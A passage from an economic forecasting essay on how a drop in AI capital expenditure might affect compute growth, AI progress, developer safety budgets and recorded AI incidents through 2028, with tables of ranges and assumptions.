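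A fall in investment could most plausibly reduce AI use by causing a recession. Jefferies, an investment bank, calculated that AI-related capital expenditure accounted for 1.39 percentage points of the US economy's 2.1% growth in the year to September 2026. If that spending had stayed level, growth might have been about 0.7%. The true effect would be smaller, since the US imports much of the equipment. The economist Krugman argues that a burst AI bubble would almost surely cause a recession, with unemployment staying high for several years. Companies might then cut their AI budgets along with everything else, or use AI to replace staff they could no longer afford, though both possibilities are speculative.

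The evidence for the other likely effects varies a good deal.

| Effect of a funding fall | Evidence from earlier cases | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing data centres stay in use | Railways and fibre networks kept running after investors lost money | Amazon's and Google's cloud revenue is growing quickly |
| Computing gets cheaper | Prices on some data routes fell by about 90% after the telecoms crash | None: chip rents rose until at least October |
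| Weak firms merge or close | Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt | Neoclouds pay far more to borrow |
| Subsidised use shrinks | Little direct evidence | None |
| Developers cut safety budgets | Industrial firms short of cash had more injuries | None published |
| Fewer developers race each other | Only theoretical models | None |

Nvidia's support for CoreWeave could delay the second and third effects. Nvidia has promised to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell, which should help keep that capacity in use and CoreWeave in business. But this promise also concentrates the losses at Nvidia if demand falls across the industry.

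If a fall in investment made computing cheaper, it would help both safety researchers and criminals. A person who wants to run an open-weight model for fraud needs no investors and would pay less for chips. A fall in funding might therefore postpone new dangerous capabilities while making existing ones easier to use. Mergers should reduce the pressure to rush by leaving fewer competitors, but more customers would depend on each remaining model, and one flaw could affect them all.

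The effect of falling investment on safety budgets is the hardest to predict. Monitoring costs money every day, and a developer close to running out of cash could easily cut it without outsiders noticing. The studies of workplace injuries make this plausible. But weaker demand would also reduce the pressure to hurry, which raised injuries in mines when metal prices were high. A bust is probably most dangerous at a firm that is short of cash but still has a frontier model and hopes to save itself by releasing the next one.

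### A forecast sheet for the end of 2028

The sheet needs a probability that investment falls, meaning lower capital expenditure at the four largest hyperscalers in 2027 than in 2026. A probability of 10% to 20% seems about right. All four spent more in the latest quarter than a year earlier, and they fund most of that spending with their own cash. Google alone has $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capital expenditure for 2026.

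The chance of a first fall in 2028 should be higher, perhaps 20% to 30%, because companies will have had time to finish current projects and limits on construction may start to hold back investment. The best guess of the forecasting firm Capital Economics is that the AI bubble will begin to burst in 2027, according to CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?* (2026). Kenneth French, an investment strategist quoted in the same article, thinks nobody has enough information to say whether share prices are too high. These probabilities are rough judgements that a forecaster should revise every quarter.

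The ranges below cover the two years to the end of 2028 unless a row gives another date. In the column for falling investment, the fall begins in 2027.

| Quantity | Investment continues | Investment falls | Assumptions | Observations that should change the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure of the four largest hyperscalers in 2027 | $0.9–1.2 trillion | $500–730 billion | Analysts' $1.04 trillion is within 15%; a fall is at most about a third | Company plans in early 2027; failed bond sales; bans on construction |
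| Compute of the largest training runs | 6–25 times today's | 1–4 times | Low end of growth follows chip sales; in a fall, budgets per run range from half to double today's | Size of new runs; chip rents; delays at large sites |
| World AI computing power | 4–6 times today's | 2–4 times | Chips stay in use; performance per dollar grows 1.49× a year | Chip sales; idle capacity; export rules |
| Rise in the ECI frontier | 22–39 points | 7–28 points | Low end in a fall: methods slow as much as compute; high ends: AI makes overall progress 1.4 times as fast | Two or more disappointing generations; new METR studies; results on real work |
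| Recorded incidents per year | 4–16 times today's | 1.5–9 times | Incidents per use fall by 12.5% to 56% a year; use grows with the capacity to serve it | A serious attack; better reporting; cuts to monitoring |

The ECI ranges overlap because AI-assisted research could fully offset a fall in funding. At the top of the range for falling investment, the frontier would still advance as fast as it does now. If AI speeds up the whole industry as much as METR believes it has sped up Anthropic, even 39 points would be too low.

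The incident range for falling investment assumes that the capacity to run agents keeps growing faster than raw computing power, as it did in the past year. Capacity would then reach 8 to 12 times today's level, compared with 21 times if investment continues. A deep recession could leave some of that capacity idle and push incidents below the range. The incident figures exclude catastrophes, which need a separate estimate.
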